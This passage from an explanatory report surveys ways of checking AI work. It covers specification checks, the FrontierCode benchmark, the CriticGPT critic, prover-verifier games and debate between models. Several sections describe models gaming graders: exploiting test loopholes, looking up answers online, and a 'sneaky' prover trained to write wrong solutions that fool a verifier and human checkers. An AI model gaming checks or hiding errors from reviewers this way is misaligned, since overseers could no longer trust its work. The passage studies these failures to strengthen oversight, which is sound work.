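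English descriptions can also be ambiguous. In 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the models' specifications followed a different reasonable reading, most often because the description did not make clear which inputs were valid. *CLEVER* counts these specifications as failures because they are not equivalent to its reference.

### Ways to check a specification

Proving two specifications equivalent is strong evidence that both are right if different people wrote them, but the theorem has to compare them properly. *CLEVER*'s version requires that a program meet the first specification on every input exactly when it meets the second on every input. Consider these two:

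- The list has at least one word, and the result is its longest word.
- The list has at least one word, and the result is its shortest word.

No program can meet either the "longest" or the "shortest" specification on an empty list. Both halves of the comparison are therefore false for every program, so the two specifications count as equivalent under the theorem. The mistake is writing "and" where the author meant "if the list has at least one word, then". Sosso and colleagues found this type of mistake in 15 references, and two of Claude's equivalence proofs succeeded because no program could meet either specification. They suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately. For the list "a", "abc" and the result "abc", the "longest" specification would hold and the "shortest" would not.

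Another method is to test a specification on examples with known answers. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did this for 581 competition problems by turning each specification into a program that accepts or rejects examples. They illustrate the method with the task of finding a number's first position in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returning −1 if the number is absent.

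| Mistake in the specification | Example that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Does not require a sorted list | Accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Rejects the correct answer when searching the first list for 24 |
| Allows any matching position | Accepts position 3 for 20 in the first list, although 20 first appears at position 1 |

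Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code. A model judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Some of the most useful examples were inputs that human competitors had designed to break one another's programs.

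*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, also has models write specifications, code and proofs. According to Sosso and colleagues, it first asks a model to prove that a specification accepts neither too much nor too little. This rarely gives an answer, so *VERINA* usually falls back on tests.

For mathematics, the nearest equivalent is to prove simple facts that should follow from a new definition. For instance, a definition of "prime" should include 2 and exclude 9. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are supporting facts and checks, and most of these have proofs. The project also runs provers on its open problems and has people inspect any that the provers solve, since an unexpectedly easy proof often means the statement is wrong.

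*OpenFrontiers* (2026) assigns this search for loopholes to AI reviewers. For each of 200 formal statements, one reviewer compared every clause with the original source, and another tried to find an easy proof or disproof. The reviewers required changes to 22 statements. After the repairs, 61 statements still had minor problems, which the reviewers did not consider serious enough to need fixing. Because the reviewers are models, they could misread the source in the same way.

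The choice of subject affects how much checking a statement needs. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which are less prone to translation errors because they rarely depend on long chains of definitions. In other fields, an expert may have to read dozens of definitions to understand one line, though that is still far less work than refereeing a long written proof. Epoch AI requires Lean proofs in its benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems because checking written proofs takes so much work.

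Verified software also needs a list of assumptions about everything outside the proof, such as the processor, the disk, the network and any unverified code. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem automatically, but it can't detect when a real disk behaves differently from the specified one. Engineers can test those assumptions directly, for example by cutting the power while a server saves its data.

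## Graders that search for failures

A test suite or specification can have gaps its author didn't notice, and a system trained on the results may find them first. Some developers therefore pay people or train models to look for outputs that a grader would misjudge. A fuzzer can search a program's inputs automatically, but finding a badly designed fix or a false step in an argument requires a person or model that can follow the work.

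### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026 to measure whether maintainers would merge a model's code. METR's study had shown that maintainers would not merge some code that passes tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, whose maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria.

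A *blocker* is a criterion that a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it, such as correct behaviour. A *non-blocker* is a quality, such as readability, that would not necessarily hold up a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so easy points for style can't make up for the failure. Otherwise the patch passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

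| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs the maintainers' tests |
| Behaviour, in complex tasks | Runs tests that a model has adapted to the patch |
| Build, style rules and existing features | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original, broken code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files the patch changes and by how many lines |
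| Code quality | Has a model score the patch against a written criterion |

To illustrate the check on the agent's own tests, suppose an agent has to fix `longest`, the function that crashes on an empty list, and write a test that would detect the bug.

| The agent's test | Result on the broken code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "a", "abc" should give "abc" | Passes | Rejected, because the test can't detect the bug |
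| An empty list should give an empty string | Fails | Accepted |
| 1 should equal 2 | Fails | Accepted, although the test is useless |

Running the tests on the repaired code as well would catch the last one, since a useful test should pass there.

The adapted tests are meant to prevent working code from failing because of a function name, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. A model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the patch's names and wording, and the grader then runs the tests as usual. The model has to tell superficial differences from real faults, which can be difficult. For example, if a program returns "Sample.app" and the test expects "Sample", a model could reasonably treat the difference as either.

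Some blockers concern faults that no test of current behaviour can detect. In one C++ project, the task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text, but the patch fails because if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new place.

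### Authors who attack their own criteria

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tests the criteria in several ways:

1. The author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Success means that the criteria are too weak.
2. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid.
3. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to cheat.
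4. The author writes four solutions of varying quality and checks that their scores spread between 0 and 100%.

Other engineers and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and the researchers also solve a random subset themselves. The process takes more than 40 hours per task, or at least 6,000 hours for all 150. That is practical for a benchmark that many developers use, but far too slow for grading everyday work.

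Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this in one place as a lower false-positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications, which would include false negatives. The figure is Cognition's own, comes from an analysis of agents' runs, and predates Scale AI's repairs to SWE-Bench Pro.

A relative improvement doesn't show how many errors remain. If the old benchmark accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, as Datacurve estimated, cutting both rates by 81% would lower them to 1.6% and 4.6%. The true figures also depend on what counts as correct, and METR's study showed that maintainers don't always agree on this. Another maintainer might dispute some of FrontierCode's blockers.

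### Version 2.0 and its scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some criteria cover thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Stricter audits also found faults in the fixes that projects had merged. In one case, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability. The reference solution now differs from the merged fix in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version.

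| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of patches that pass is higher than these scores, because a patch can meet every blocker and still lose points for quality.

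Cognition also makes SWE-2, one of the models in the table, so it could have trained the model to suit its own benchmark. The scores show little sign of this. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the older version of the benchmark and 6.2 on the newer one, so the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new tasks and criteria.

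Careful criteria don't help if an agent can look up the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use. Blocking all internet access would sometimes go too far because, as Cursor points out, some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses a project's surrounding context.

### Does a model-scored rubric bring back weak judgment?

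A model that scores code quality can be too generous, as the model judges were when they gave full credit to medical answers that met only part of a criterion. FrontierCode limits this problem by using ordinary tests for correctness wherever possible, so a patch that looks good still gets zero if a test catches the fault. But a model also adapts some of these tests, and a mistake in adapting them could let a broken patch through.

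A model in training can try far more ways to cheat than an author and Devin can, so the authors' attacks offer less protection there. To address this when training SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly used earlier versions of the model to strengthen its graders. Those versions are likely to find many of the same loopholes as the model in training, though a later version could still find new ones.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

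Nobody can spend 40 hours writing criteria for every answer a chatbot gives. A cheaper option is a *critic*, a model that reads an output and lists its faults for a person to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had planted:

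1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The contractor compared three model-written critiques with their own description and rated them all.
4. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

Because the contractor had planted the bug, they knew what a good critique should mention. Without planted bugs, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained on their ratings did much worse. The team twice updated the critic used in step 2, so later bugs had to get past a better critic.

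For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs without help. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

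Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented faults, because they often deleted its comments. They still reported more invented faults and trivial complaints than contractors who worked alone.

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Suppose each comment independently has a 30% chance of identifying the real bug and a 20% chance of describing an invented one. A critique with two comments would then mention the real bug 51% of the time and include an invented one 36% of the time. With four comments, those figures rise to 76% and 59%.

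To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of comments

For instance, one critique might score 1.0 with two comments and another 0.6 with five. At a weight of 0.1 per comment, the first has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. Raising the weight to 0.2 puts the second ahead, 1.6 to 1.4.

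A higher weight makes sense when someone will check every comment. NIST, the US standards agency, took this approach when it built model reviewers to find cheating in records of agents' work. It started with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search. People then read the flagged cases and refined the criteria.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people who saw its critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. If it had flagged half of the answers and the rest were sound, the rate for all of them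 would be 12%. Some raters may also have believed incorrect criticisms.

### Weaker critics and critics as targets

CriticGPT started from the same base model as the ChatGPT model it was compared with, so a critic does not have to be stronger than the system it reviews. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT's success on planted bugs without critic training would have taken about 30 times as much computing in initial training.

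More recent work suggests that a critic can be weaker. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small trained critics helped six coding agents solve more SWE-bench Verified tasks, with gains of 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Trained critics always did better than untrained ones. However, several of the agents solved fewer than 22% of tasks without a critic, so they made more easy-to-catch mistakes than a leading agent would.

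Speed and cost also favour small critics. Cognition wanted a tool that would find bugs on demand while a developer wrote code. It found that the leading models good enough for the job were too slow and expensive, so it trained a specialised open model. The model had to find subtle bugs without annoying users with false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues did not test what happens when a model trains on ratings made with a critic's help, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own, which could harm the model being trained.

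One safeguard is to check the critic's predictions against execution results. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a coding model and a critic together on the same programs. The critic predicts whether each program will pass its tests and explains why. The coding model learns from the critic only when the critic's predictions agree with the actual results for the current group of programs, so a program that fails its tests gets no reward for convincing the critic. Cao and He report better results on eight coding benchmarks, with fewer training steps, than when training with execution alone.

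This safeguard depends on the quality of the tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic to read the record of an agent's work and predict whether the result passes the tests, with a reward of 1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. If the tests accept a broken patch, a critic that correctly calls it broken receives −1. Such a critic can reduce the need to run tests, but its training does not reward it for finding failures the tests miss.

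### Training a solver against a checker

A critic examines work after another model has finished it, but developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this on school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions grew long and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

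The team then trained two models against each other. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it should write wrong ones that do. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using an equal mix of both from earlier provers.
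2. The prover trains on other problems, with rewards that depend on its role, the verifier's score and the known answer.
3. The team adds the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, resets both models and starts again.

Let s be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for the prover's solutions to that problem in the same role.

| Role | Solution | Reward if s is above 0 | Reward otherwise |
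|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | s | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −s | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −s | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | s | −1 |

In early rounds, the sneaky solutions contained obvious nonsense. Later ones could contain a single small error. In one, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and has each flatmate pay $100 instead of $75.

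### What the training did for people

To test the helpful prover, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

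People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that errors hidden from a small model can be hidden from people too. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could have made them less accurate in later rounds, although practice should have helped.

The method works when the verifier is weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Verifiers pretrained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave good results. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a verifier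 like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The team also attacked the verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the team tried. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

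Two changes to the reward show how such training can go wrong. In one version, any solution that didn't fit the prover's role got the same fixed penalty, however convincing it was. The helpful and sneaky solutions then developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style, which indicates who wrote a solution but not whether it is correct. In the other, the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, as in ordinary RLHF. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% in most rounds. Training the verifier on those failures generally delayed the drop in accuracy in later rounds, but in the pilot it did not make solutions clearly easier for people to judge.

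The main drawback is that every training problem needs a known answer. Developers would most like help with work that has no known answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether clear writing learned on arithmetic would carry over to that work.

### Debate between models

A lone prover can choose what to show the checker, but a second model can point out what the first omits. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge could not see the story and read at most 900 words of argument. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser that argued for the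 right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Human judges also had a good sense of when a debate had settled the question. In debates they could only read, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

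Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of their argument at each turn. Another model chose the version most likely to convince the judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the side with the right answer gained more from the selection, but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. Training on human approval had similarly made a lone model's wrong answers more convincing. The result held for judges that the team had not used to select the arguments.

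This is encouraging evidence about optimising against a judge, but choosing among 16 arguments applies only mild pressure. Reinforcement learning over thousands of steps could find tricks that this selection did not. Selecting the best arguments also takes a lot of compute, since a three-round debate with 16 versions per turn requires generating 96 arguments to get the six that the judge reads.

The judges' only disadvantage was that they didn't have the story, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, as often happens with a research-level proof. Verified quotations were also essential, because without them the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story to fit it. When judges still chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by picking weak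 quotations.

Khan and colleagues cite other studies in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2023 study that found no benefit from debates between models on QuALITY.

Debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether this holds when one model argues with a person. When people were unsure of the answer, true and false claims were equally persuasive. False claims did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and that advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Those conversations had no opposing debater, so they are closer to the single-adviser test, but they involve the judges who most need a debate, those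 who don't already know the answer.
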